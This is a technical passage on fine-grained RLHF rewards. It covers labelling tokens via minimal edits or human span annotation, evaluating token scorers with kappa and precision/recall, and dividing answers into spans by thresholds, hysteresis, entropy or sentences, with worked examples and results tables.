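DATC's weights raised the win rate only when they fell on the right tokens. A training run can show whether they did, but only slowly and indirectly. Labeling individual tokens and comparing the scores with the labels is more direct, and the same kind of label can also train a scorer. People could judge every token, but Wu and colleagues, who developed P2T, consider this too expensive at the scale a reward model needs. Most token labels therefore come from a language model that edits answers.

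### Labels from a minimal edit

The editor gets a prompt and the rejected answer, with an instruction to improve the answer while changing as little as possible. A program then lines up the two versions. Tokens that the editor deleted or replaced count as negative, tokens that it added or substituted count as positive, and everything else is neutral. If the editor changes the bee sentence to "Bees pollinate plants and are flying insects that buzz", the labels are:

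| | Bees | pollinate | plants | and | are | 6th word | 7th word | that | 9th word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | feathered: negative | birds: negative | neutral | bark: negative |
| Edited answer | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | flying: positive | insects: positive | neutral | buzz: positive |

The program lines up the texts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of the rejected answer *a* and the first *j* tokens of the edited answer *b*:

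$$D(i,j) = \min\big\{\, D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbb{1}[a_i \neq b_j] \,\big\}$$

The three options are deleting a token, adding one, and either substituting or keeping one. The program fills in a table of these distances from the start of both texts, then traces the path with the fewest edits back from the end to identify those edits. The two bee sentences differ by three substitutions.

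### Training a scorer on edits

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, short for token-level continuous reward, used GPT-4 as the editor. It also saw the chosen answer, and had to work out why people preferred that one before revising the rejected one. The labels then trained a discriminator, a model that outputs the probability *D*<sub>t</sub> that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text up to that token. Its training target *p*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one:

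$$\mathcal{L} = -p_t \log D_t - (1-p_t)\log(1-D_t), \qquad r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

The second formula turns the probability into a reward between −1 and 1. The loss is lowest when *D*<sub>t</sub> equals the average target for that token in that context, so the ideal reward is the token's chance of being positive minus its chance of being negative. A reward near zero can mean that editors leave the token alone or that they remove it about as often as they add it.

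The experiments used Llama 2 7B and a dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A fifth of the data went to supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model and reinforcement learning got two fifths each. GPT-4 scored the results out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations:

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| PPO, one reward per answer, reward model trained on GPT-4's edited pairs | 4.21 |
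| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA, an earlier method with fixed token rewards from edits | 4.35 |
| PPO, one reward per answer, original pairs | 4.68 |
| ReMax, a simpler relative of PPO | 4.76 |
| PPO with the discriminator's verdicts rounded to +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 |
| PPO with the discriminator's continuous rewards | 5.04 |

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 rated the continuous version above ordinary PPO 77% of the time. Five human annotators compared answers from four of the systems on 100 prompts and chose the continuous version's answer 45% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

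The rounded version is the most relevant to masks because they also discard the size of a score. It counted a token as neutral when the discriminator was less than 60% confident either way. Rounding kept more than half, but not all, of the gain over ordinary PPO.

When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer answers, which contained more positive tokens. When they removed the positive rewards instead, it wrote shorter answers, which incurred fewer penalties. Both versions drifted far from the starting model.

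Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used edits without turning them into labels. Claude 2 revised the rejected answers in AlpacaFarm, a framework for testing preference learning, without seeing the chosen ones. The original and the revision then formed a new pair, with the revision as the chosen answer. Their reward model gives every token a reward and averages these into a score for the answer:

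$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trains the model on the difference between the two scores. If both versions have length *T*, and the tokens they share earn the same rewards in each, those rewards cancel. Only the set *C* of changed positions remains:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in C} r_t^{\mathrm{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in C} r_t^{\mathrm{original}}\right)$$

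Suppose each new word in the bee sentence scores 2 and each word it replaced scores −2. The two sentences' average scores then differ by 12/9, or 1.33, which gives the edited sentence a 79% chance of being preferred. The same three corrections in a 90-word answer would give only a 53% chance, because the difference of 12 is divided by 90 instead of 9.

The cancellation is an assumption that the loss doesn't enforce. The word "that" follows "insects" in one version and "birds" in the other, so the model can give it a different reward in each and put some of the credit for the edit there. The loss also constrains only the total reward for the changed words. A close edit narrows down where the credit can go, but the partial-answer objection still applies.

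Xu and colleagues used LLaMA 7B as the policy and Claude as the judge to measure win rates against an OpenAI model, Davinci003. Their comparison figure for ordinary PPO was 46.5%. PPO with edited pairs reached 51.2% (±1.8 points) with one reward per answer and 51.6% (±1.8 points) with token rewards. Training on edited pairs raised the rate at which the reward model picked the better answer from 58.2% to 85.2%, and PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

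The two studies give conflicting evidence about where the gain comes from. In one, edited pairs with a single reward per answer did worse than the original pairs, so the token rewards must have produced the improvement. In the other, the edited pairs produced almost all of it, and the 0.4 points from token rewards could easily be chance. The TLCR comparison is more trustworthy because its developers ran each experiment three times, while Xu and colleagues took their PPO baseline from the AlpacaFarm paper. But in both studies the same family of models edited the data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning a style that the judge scores highly. The human comparison in the TLCR study is the best evidence against that explanation, though it is small.

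Later researchers have tended to trust edit-based labels less. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, keep the idea of revision but don't generate an edited text. They ask a model how likely each existing token would be if it were rewriting the answer to be better, and how likely if it were rewriting it to be worse:

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5$$

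Because such scores are noisy, they add them to DPO as a small correction and keep the whole-answer comparison as the main training signal. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 35.9% to 40.3%. Using DPO's own implicit rewards as the correction gave 36.9%.

### What editing gets wrong

A bad sentence usually has several good corrections, and each gives different labels. Here are three ways to make the bee sentence true:

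| Edited answer | Edits | Negative words in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bees pollinate plants and are flying insects that buzz. | 3 | feathered, birds, bark |
| Bees pollinate plants. | 6 | and, are, feathered, birds, that, bark |
| Bees pollinate plants and are not feathered birds that bark. | 1 | None |

The smallest edit adds one word and marks none of the existing words as wrong, so an editor that follows its instructions too literally would label the false words as neutral. Aligning the two versions also involves some arbitrary choices. If the editor removes one of two identical words, either could be marked as wrong, and if it moves a correct phrase, the program treats the move as a deletion and an addition.

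One remedy would be to sample ten edits and give each token a negative score equal to the share of edits that removed it. "Feathered" might then get −0.9 and "and" −0.3. A discriminator already does something like this by averaging over similar cases in its training data, but neither study measures how much the labels change from one edit to the next.

Omissions are a harder problem. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, the editor adds a warning, and every word of the warning gets a positive label. The rejected answer has no negative tokens because its fault is an omission. A mask that keeps only negative tokens in rejected answers would skip this answer, even though people may have rejected it because of the missing warning.

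An edit can also reflect the editor's taste. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an answer explains that part of an image-generating system decides whether data is "real or fake". Claude changed this to "real or artificially generated", so "fake" was labelled negative even though it was correct. Claude also added a closing sentence praising the technique, all of which was labelled positive. TLCR's discriminator penalised the word "samoosa". Its developers attributed the penalty to an apparent spelling error, but this is the usual spelling in South Africa.

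Nikulkov points out that the quality of the labels is limited by how well the editor can make targeted changes. Current models would probably make fewer clumsy edits than GPT-4 and Claude 2. But even a better editor would have to choose among valid corrections, and it couldn't attribute an omission to a word in the rejected answer.

A model can also label the good and bad parts of an answer by quoting them instead of rewriting the answer. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o quotes these parts, and a program searches the answer for each exact quotation and identifies the tokens it covers. Between 0.93% and 2.47% of the quotations failed to match the text, depending on the dataset, and about 30% of tokens received a nonzero reward. Quoting avoids the accidental labels that rewriting creates, but the labels still depend on the model's judgment and can't mark what is missing from the answer.

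### Asking people to mark the text

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark errors in answers to factual questions. When two people marked the same 300 answers, they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error and whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore trained one reward model on sentences and another on clauses.

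Omissions were handled separately, with a label on the whole answer and a third reward model. Annotators also marked the sentences in the source passages that contained the missing information. This suits omissions better than an edit does, because it records what was missing without marking any words in the answer as wrong. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

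Training on the three reward models reduced every type of error compared with ordinary preference-based RLHF. In a separate test on toxic language with GPT-2, giving a reward after each sentence lowered the average worst-case toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward at the end of the text. An automatic toxicity detector supplied those rewards, so the result is evidence for finer-grained rewards but not for human labels in particular.

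In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, gave reasons, and then chose the better of two answers. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing without highlighting or giving reasons. Agreement between annotators was moderate on the better answer and negligible on the exact highlights. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so annotators mostly marked longer passages even though they could mark single words.

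CH-Wang and colleagues don't treat the low agreement as noise, because the annotators weren't asked to find every fault and might well have agreed with each other's highlights if shown them. Unmarked text therefore isn't necessarily neutral, which makes the data unsuitable for measuring how many faults a scorer misses.

The model used the highlights to rewrite one disliked passage at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the one before. In head-to-head human comparisons, the policy trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on the annotators' choices between answers. Going straight to the final rewrite gave 1612, which isn't significantly different from 1634. Intermediate versions can be inconsistent, with a corrected opening and an uncorrected ending, and DPO training on them sometimes broke down badly.

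Sentence labels are easier to reproduce than token labels, but they also cover words that aren't wrong. A labeller would mark the whole bee sentence as false, including "pollinate plants". *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) also scores sentences, using only whole-answer comparisons. The coding-agent feedback in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also has positive, neutral and negative labels, but each covers the agent's whole response to a request.

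### Checking a token scorer

Most developers of token scorers have checked them by training a policy and seeing whether it improves. Zhou and colleagues inspected three examples and wrote in 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards. No test set from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide one for ordinary answers. ProcessBench comes closest, but it covers only mathematics. Zhang, whose survey runs to July 2026, still calls the lack of standard benchmarks for credit assignment a major obstacle.

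Anyone who wants to rely on token scores therefore has to build a test. It should use new prompts, answered by the policy that will be trained, because a scorer that works on old answers may fail on new ones. At least two people should label every part of each answer as positive, negative or neutral, and list omissions separately. Storing the labels as character positions, as *Text2Grad* does with its quotations, makes them usable with any tokenizer.

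The labellers' agreement comes first, since nobody can expect a scorer to match labels that people can't reproduce. Simple percentages are misleading when most tokens are neutral. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people each label 80% of tokens neutral, 10% positive and 10% negative, they will agree on 66% of tokens by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.41. If kappa is low for tokens but high for sentences, the test should work at the sentence level, and the mask probably should too.

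Accuracy has the same weakness. TLCR's discriminator matched 81.4% of held-out token labels, but these came from GPT-4's edits and not from people, and the paper gives no breakdown by class. The invented results below, for 1,000 tokens, show why a breakdown matters:

| Human label | Scorer: negative | Scorer: neutral | Scorer: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
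| Neutral | 90 | 690 | 40 | 820 |
| Positive | 5 | 25 | 50 | 80 |

This scorer labels 80% of the tokens correctly, while labeling every token neutral would be correct for 82%. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the scorer's negative labels that are correct, which is 60 of 155, or 39%. Recall is the share of truly negative tokens that it labels negative, which is 60 of 100. For positive tokens, precision is 53% and recall is 63%. Labeling every token neutral would give a recall of zero for both negative and positive tokens.

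For a mask that trains only on negative tokens in rejected answers, low precision means penalizing good words, and low recall means leaving errors uncorrected. Which is worse depends on the use, so the cutoffs should be set on separate data before the test. The scorer should also do better than its own scores shuffled within each answer. Margins of error should come from resampling whole answers, because neighbouring tokens tend to be right or wrong together.

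Paraphrasing tests whether the scores depend on meaning or wording. When someone rewords a passage without changing its claims, its average score should stay on the same side of the cutoff. Each rewrite in a second set should introduce one error, and the score should fall only at that error. The model that supplied the training edits shouldn't write the paraphrases, or the test may again reward that model's style.

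When labellers disagree about a token, its effect on the outcome can provide a further check. Zhang recommends replacing the disputed unit with a stated alternative, continuing from the same point many times, and comparing the final rewards. For the bee sentence, we would stop after "are", continue many times from both "feathered" and "flying", and compare the average rewards. Repeating identical branches shows how much of the difference is noise. The result still depends on the reward model and the chosen alternative, so it can supplement human labels but not replace them.

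All these figures should be reported by domain, since an average can hide a complete failure. Nikulkov's method, for example, was much worse at finding mathematical errors after training on general preferences than after training on mathematics. Christian and colleagues found that reward models can also penalize ordinary words for minority groups, so a test for a general chat model needs many harmless sentences containing those words.

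## Dividing an answer into positive, negative and neutral spans

Even a scorer that passes these tests only gives each token a number, but masking requires deciding whether to train on that token. The simplest rule is a cutoff, with tokens above it labelled good and those below it labelled bad. But scores vary so much from token to token that a cutoff can give neighbouring words in one phrase opposite labels. Researchers have tried to get longer and steadier spans by smoothing the labels or by dividing the text into larger units before judging it.

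### Pivot tokens, a baseline and a mask

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba first published their method as *Adaptive Dense Reward*. They score each token in an answer and look for pivot tokens, whose scores differ sharply from that of the token before. Each pivot starts a new segment, so the boundaries depend on the scores rather than on punctuation. They object to cutting at fixed symbols because the resulting segments often miss what matters in a conversation. In code completion, for example, the important information is concentrated where the model fills the gap.

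They then compare the scores *r*<sub>t</sub> with a baseline *b* and set the mask:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is chosen and } r_t > b \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is rejected and } r_t \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign-agreement mask keeps only the good tokens in chosen answers, because training makes those answers more likely, and only the bad tokens in rejected answers, because training makes those less likely. When there are no pairs, as in PPO, Li and colleagues sort the sampled answers into preferred and non-preferred by reward or advantage. They give colloquial phrases and formatting characters as examples of text worth protecting in a bad answer.

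The mask can remove a token's training signal but can't reverse it. If the mask covers "bark" in a chosen answer, training doesn't reinforce the word, but it doesn't lower the word's probability either.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) found that between about 8% and 38% of the segments in failed answers raised the expected reward, while only 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers lowered it. These figures come from diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. If preference data are similar, the mask will mostly protect good text in rejected answers and change little in chosen ones. However, a chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may contain more errors than an answer that succeeded at a task.

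Li and colleagues adjust the baseline dynamically instead of fixing one value. If the baseline is the average score within each answer, some tokens must fall below it unless all the scores are equal. The mask would then drop part of a flawless chosen answer and penalize part of a flawless rejected one. An average over many answers avoids this problem, but only works if scores are comparable across those answers.

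Scores close to the baseline are the least reliable, so Li and colleagues add a neutral zone of half-width δ around it:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(r_t - b) & \text{if } |r_t - b| > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token is good (+1) if its score is more than δ above the baseline, bad (−1) if it is more than δ below, and neutral (0) in between.

The paper presents these three values as a mask, but they make more sense as labels for the sign-agreement mask, which would keep +1 tokens in chosen answers and −1 tokens in rejected ones, and drop neutral tokens from both. If the values were used as multipliers, training would reinforce the negative tokens in rejected answers. For example, with an advantage of −1 and a label of −1, "bark" would get a weight of +1 and become more likely.

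### A Schmitt trigger without its memory

Li and colleagues call this rule a Schmitt trigger, after a circuit that Otto Schmitt invented in 1934. The circuit turns a noisy voltage into a clean high or low output. The output goes high when the input rises above an upper threshold and goes low only when the input falls below a lower one. While the input is between the two thresholds, the output keeps its last value. This behavior, called hysteresis, stops small fluctuations around one threshold from flipping the output back and forth.

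The formula in the paper has the two thresholds but no memory. It labels a token in the middle as neutral whatever came before. A rule with real hysteresis would be

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r_t > b + \delta \\ -1 & \text{if } r_t < b - \delta \\ \ell_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a neutral label before the first token. The two rules have opposite effects on the number of spans. The neutral zone adds a third label, and with it more places where the label can change, whereas hysteresis removes changes.

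The bee sentence shows the difference. Here it has ten tokens, including the full stop, and a new set of invented scores, with *b* = 0 and δ = 0.2:

| | Bees | pollinate | plants | and | are | feathered | birds | that | bark | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plain threshold | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | − | + |
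| Neutral zone | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − | 0 | − | + |
| Hysteresis | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

The sign-agreement mask then keeps these tokens:

| Rule | Spans | Kept if the answer is chosen | Kept if the answer is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | 5 | Bees, pollinate, plants, are, full stop | and, feathered, birds, that, bark |
| Neutral zone | 6 | Bees, pollinate, full stop | feathered, birds, bark |
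| Hysteresis | 3 | Bees, pollinate, plants, and, are, full stop | feathered, birds, that, bark |

The plain threshold penalizes "and" in a rejected answer for a score of −0.1, which could easily be noise. The neutral zone avoids this by dropping the four weakest scores, but it trains on only three tokens in either case. It also splits the false phrase by marking "that" as neutral between two negative words. Hysteresis keeps the phrase whole and divides the answer roughly as a reader would.

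However, the labels hysteresis gives to words with weak scores are guesses. The scores of "plants", "and" and "are" are too weak to determine a label, so these words inherit the label of "pollinate". If the same rule ran from right to left, they would inherit a bad label from "feathered", and training would lower the probability of "plants" in a rejected answer. Hysteresis can also switch labels late. If an answer goes wrong gradually, the first doubtful words keep the good label until a score crosses the lower threshold.

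The full stop is a separate span because its score is just above the neutral zone. With δ = 0.35, it would join the false phrase, leaving two spans. Punctuation sometimes gets large token scores for no obvious reason, as happened with DPO's implicit rewards, so a minimum span length may be worth adding.

Pivot tokens can produce the same three spans. If a pivot is any token whose score differs from the previous token's by more than 0.6, the pivots are "feathered" and the full stop. The three segments have average scores of 0.24, −0.475 and 0.3, which are all outside the neutral zone. The first is only just outside it, because three words with weak scores pull the average below the scores of "Bees" and "pollinate".

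### When longer spans reduce error

Giving a whole segment one score removes some noise but also erases real differences between its tokens. Li and colleagues argue only in words that single-token scores are too noisy and that fixed steps fit the content badly, but a simple error formula can make the trade-off exact. Suppose token *t* has a true score μ<sub>t</sub>, its measured score contains independent noise of variance σ², and every token in a segment gets the segment's average measured score. With *K* segments *S*<sub>k</sub>, the expected total squared error is

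$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in S_k} (\mu_t - \bar\mu_k)^2 + K\sigma^2$$

where μ̄<sub>k</sub> is the average true score in segment *k*. The first term is the cost of averaging unlike tokens. The second is the noise that remains. An average of *n* scores has a noise variance of σ²/*n*, and *n* tokens receive it, so each segment adds σ² whatever its length.

If the invented scores for the bee sentence are the true ones, the errors are as follows:

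| Division | Cost of averaging | Total error, σ² = 0.2 | Total error, σ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One span | 1.82 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Three spans | 0.56 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Ten single tokens | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Of the three divisions, the formula favors single tokens when the scorer's noise variance is below 0.08, three spans when it is between 0.08 and about 0.63, and a single span when it is higher. Choosing between them therefore requires measuring the scorer's noise.

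The high variance of token rewards that Li and colleagues report includes both noise and real differences between words, such as the drop at "feathered". One way to separate the two is to score the same tokens with several reward models trained on different samples of the data and see how much each token's score varies across them, although this would miss errors the models share.

The formula's accuracy also depends on the noise being independent across tokens. When each token's score is the change in a prefix score, an error that raises one token's score lowers the next one's by the same amount. Errors inside a segment therefore cancel, and averages over longer spans are more accurate than the formula predicts. When each token's score is the prefix score itself, a reward model that misjudges an opening may misjudge the next ten tokens in the same way, so averaging removes much less of the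 error. The formula also treats the boundaries as fixed, but pivot-token and hysteresis methods find them using the same noisy scores, so a large error at one word can create a false boundary there.

Squared error isn't quite the right measure for a mask, because a mask uses only the sign of a score. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance 0.2 and the three spans are fixed in advance. On its own, "bark" has a 13% chance of scoring above zero and so getting the wrong label. Averaging over "feathered birds that bark" reduces that chance to 2%. But averaging raises the chance of a wrong label for "Bees" from 9% to 12%, because the weak scores of the words after it pull the average towards zero.

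### Boundaries from uncertainty

If noisy scores make unreliable boundaries, the boundaries could come from somewhere else. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used the uncertainty of the supervised fine-tuned model. Its entropy before token *t* is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

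where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many would fit. Yin and colleagues started a new segment wherever it exceeded 1.75, which, in natural logarithms, is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. They reasoned that words within a phrase are easy to predict from the ones before, while the start of a new phrase is harder. In the bee sentence, "feathered" would probably start a segment, since almost anything could follow "are".

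Entropy determines where a segment starts but not whether it is good. For that, Yin and colleagues trained a new reward model on ordinary whole-answer comparisons. It scores each segment, and the average of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. During PPO they divided each segment's reward equally among its tokens. They also trained reward models and policies for other units, starting from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench answers, and the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for long answers:

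| Unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.9% | 14.4% | 25.1% | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Entropy segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 34.0% | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 27.2% | 7.58 | 1,940 |

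Entropy segments ranked first on every measure of quality. They also beat whole answers and tokens on two other base models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the Arena-Hard win rates were 30.4% for segments, 26.0% for tokens and 18.7% for whole answers. Tokens beat whole answers on Arena-Hard with both of these models but did worse than whole answers with Phi-3-mini. The sentence version appears only in the Phi-3-mini comparison, and its splitter also cut at commas, colons and semicolons, so many of its "sentences" were clauses.

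An entropy cutoff of 1.5 made segments too short and gave a weaker policy than cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25, which produced segments averaging about 10 to 22 tokens. The whole bee sentence has only ten tokens, so useful segments for PPO may be longer than the phrases in the worked example.

Yin and colleagues found that the average and spread of segment rewards vary with position in the answer, and they rescaled each reward to account for this. When they used a single average and spread for all positions, the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1% to 17.3%, a bigger difference than between any two units in the table. Span labelling with a fixed baseline has a similar problem. If scores tend to be lower at one end of the answer, the mask will label ordinary text there as bad.

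Another result supports the partial-answer objection. When Yin and colleagues scored the same segments with an ordinary whole-answer reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%, from 18.9% before PPO. Good segment boundaries don't make up for a reward model that has never learned to judge partial answers. A mask uses only the sign of each score, so it may tolerate more error, but the sign must still be right.

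### Fixed shares and fixed lengths

A cutoff lets the number of segments vary between answers. In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead placed boundaries at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy in each answer. Their segments averaged about three tokens, much shorter than those that worked best for Yin and colleagues. The tasks also differed, since Gao and colleagues trained models to solve reasoning problems, many with images, and rewarded correct final answers.

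They compared four ways of dividing the reasoning, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Boundaries | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines | 41.6% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Steps the model numbers itself | 41.6% | 48.1% | 42.8% |
| After a fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.4% | 45.0% | 41.6% |
| Top 30% by entropy | 52.8% | 47.3% | 45.8% |

Entropy performed clearly better on Geo3K, the geometry set that also supplied the training questions, but slightly worse than numbered steps on LogicVista. On Geo3K, accuracy rose as Gao and colleagues increased the share from 10% to 30%, then declined.

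They also found that the tokens with the highest entropy coincided with large jumps in the value function more often than chance would predict, and the link grew stronger during training. Entropy boundaries and pivot tokens should therefore overlap. But a surprising word needn't be good or bad, and an error can occur where entropy is low, so neither method can fully replace the other.

A fixed share can select tokens as well as boundaries. SePO, a variant of DPO, keeps the top-scoring share of tokens in each chosen answer and the bottom-scoring share in each rejected one. With a share of 30%, it would keep "Bees", "pollinate" and the full stop if the bee sentence were chosen, and "feathered", "birds" and "bark" if it were rejected. The neutral zone keeps the same tokens in this example, but the two methods can differ on other answers. If a rejected answer of ten tokens had no errors, a fixed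 share would still penalize three tokens, whereas a neutral zone with a sound baseline would penalize none. However, a fixed share needs no baseline and keeps the amount of training text constant, which makes experiments easier to compare.

*MA-RLHF* (2024) tried simpler divisions, including phrases identified by a parser and runs of a fixed number of tokens. Another version ended a span at a token that made the text harder to predict. Fixed runs take the least computation, but their boundaries don't depend on meaning. Runs of three tokens would divide the bee sentence into "Bees pollinate plants", "and are feathered", "birds that bark" and the full stop. The second run averages −0.23, so a mask would penalize "and are" along with "feathered".

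### Sentences as units

Sentences are an obvious unit because people can judge them, as the annotation studies showed. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* scores each sentence by the change in the prefix score from its beginning to its end. Writing *s*<sub>i</sub> for the prefix score after sentence *i*, the score for an answer of *n* sentences is

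$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

The model learns the weights *w*<sub>i</sub>, which are larger for sentences after which the partial answer is closer in meaning to the full one. If every weight were the same constant, all the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-answer reward model. Unequal weights keep the intermediate scores in the loss, so the preference data can influence them. But the data don't determine each sentence's score, because the loss compares only the weighted totals.

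The researchers trained three reward models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers:

| Unit | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 92.3% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| Token | 94.7% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Sentence | 95.0% | 61.8% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 80.7% |

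They then trained a policy with each of the three models and compared the policies on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The policy trained with sentence rewards beat the one trained with whole-answer rewards 58.5% of the time, but 51.4% after correction for length. It beat the policy trained with token rewards 53.4% of the time before the correction and 62.8% after.

As in the segment experiments, an ordinary reward model scored parts of an answer poorly. The policy trained with the sentence model beat one trained with sentence rewards from the whole-answer model 76.5% of the time. The researchers divided answers with a trained segmenter because a full stop can also appear in a decimal number or a line of code. The quality of the division mattered too, as a policy trained with the smallest segmenter won only 39% of comparisons with one trained with the medium segmenter. The largest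 segmenter made almost no further difference.

Rewards can also be assigned at both the sentence and token levels. *S2T-RLHF* divides the reward first among sentences and then among the tokens within each sentence, with limits on how far the token rewards can vary. The paper compares the full method with versions that use only one level, training Gemma 2 9B with PPO. Early in training, the sentence version had a higher reward than the token version and stayed closer to the reference model. The token version was more likely to become unstable at aggressive settings, but it finished with a higher reward than the sentence version, and the full method finished highest. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's answers to the sentence version's in 54.5% of comparisons and the sentence version's in 35.4%, with the rest tied. This suggests that sentence labels may be safer for a mask early in training,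 while the reward model and policy are poorly matched, and that finer labels may be worth adding later.

### Why step scores sometimes do worse

Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about fixed steps. They had annotators rate individual sentences in HelpSteer, a dataset of general requests, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained a process reward model on the ratings. On general tasks, the model's step scores were a less accurate measure of answer quality than a score for the whole answer. The problem was worst in long texts and in passages with little information, such as articles and answers based on retrieved documents.

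Differences between categories explain most of the apparent contradiction in the sentence-level results. The sentence model beat the whole-answer model by 7.1 points in reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of its average gain. It gained 2.7 points in chat, 0.9 in hard chat and 0.2 in safety. Its advantage on AlpacaEval's general instructions was also small after correction for length. Both studies therefore fit the view that sentence scores help most when an answer consists of steps that can be right or wrong, and less when its quality depends on organisation, tone or what it leaves out.

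The process reward model learned from ratings of separate sentences, but a sentence that looks fine in isolation may be redundant or irrelevant in context. The sentence-level model learned from comparisons of whole answers and could give unimportant sentences little weight. Its better accuracy may come as much from this weighting as from scoring each sentence. With every sentence weighted equally, its accuracy on RewardBench fell to 78.0%, the same as the whole-answer model's.

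None of these figures measures whether the span labels are right. RewardBench tests the choice between two complete answers, and a model could choose the better answer while crediting the wrong sentence. The training comparisons are closer to the purpose of a mask, but they use the size of each reward as well as its sign.

### When later words reverse earlier ones

Li and colleagues illustrate the weakness of fixed steps with the sentence "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." The first clause is false, but the whole sentence is true. Suppose the prefix score drops by 0.9 at "fruit", rises by 0.1 at both "which" and the second "is", rises by 0.9 at "incorrect", and otherwise stays the same. We leave out the full stop and use the same baseline and neutral zone as before.

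The plain threshold labels everything through the comma as bad, because the printed mask counts a score exactly at the baseline as bad. It labels "which is incorrect" as good. The neutral zone marks only "fruit" as bad and only "incorrect" as good. Hysteresis is worse because it carries the bad label from "fruit" through the comma and "which is", so in a rejected answer it would penalize the policy for beginning to correct itself.

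Splitting at pivot tokens doesn't solve the problem either. With a jump threshold of 0.6, the comma after "fruit" also counts as a pivot, because the score rises from −0.9 back to zero. The segments are then the opening six words, "fruit", the comma with "which is", and "incorrect". This protects the start of the correction but still separates the false claim from the word that retracts it.

Larger units help only if the boundary is in the right place. Splitting at commas, as in the segment experiments, would give the false clause its own score. A full-sentence unit has a total change of +0.2 and an average close to zero, so the whole sentence would fall in the neutral zone and be left out of training.

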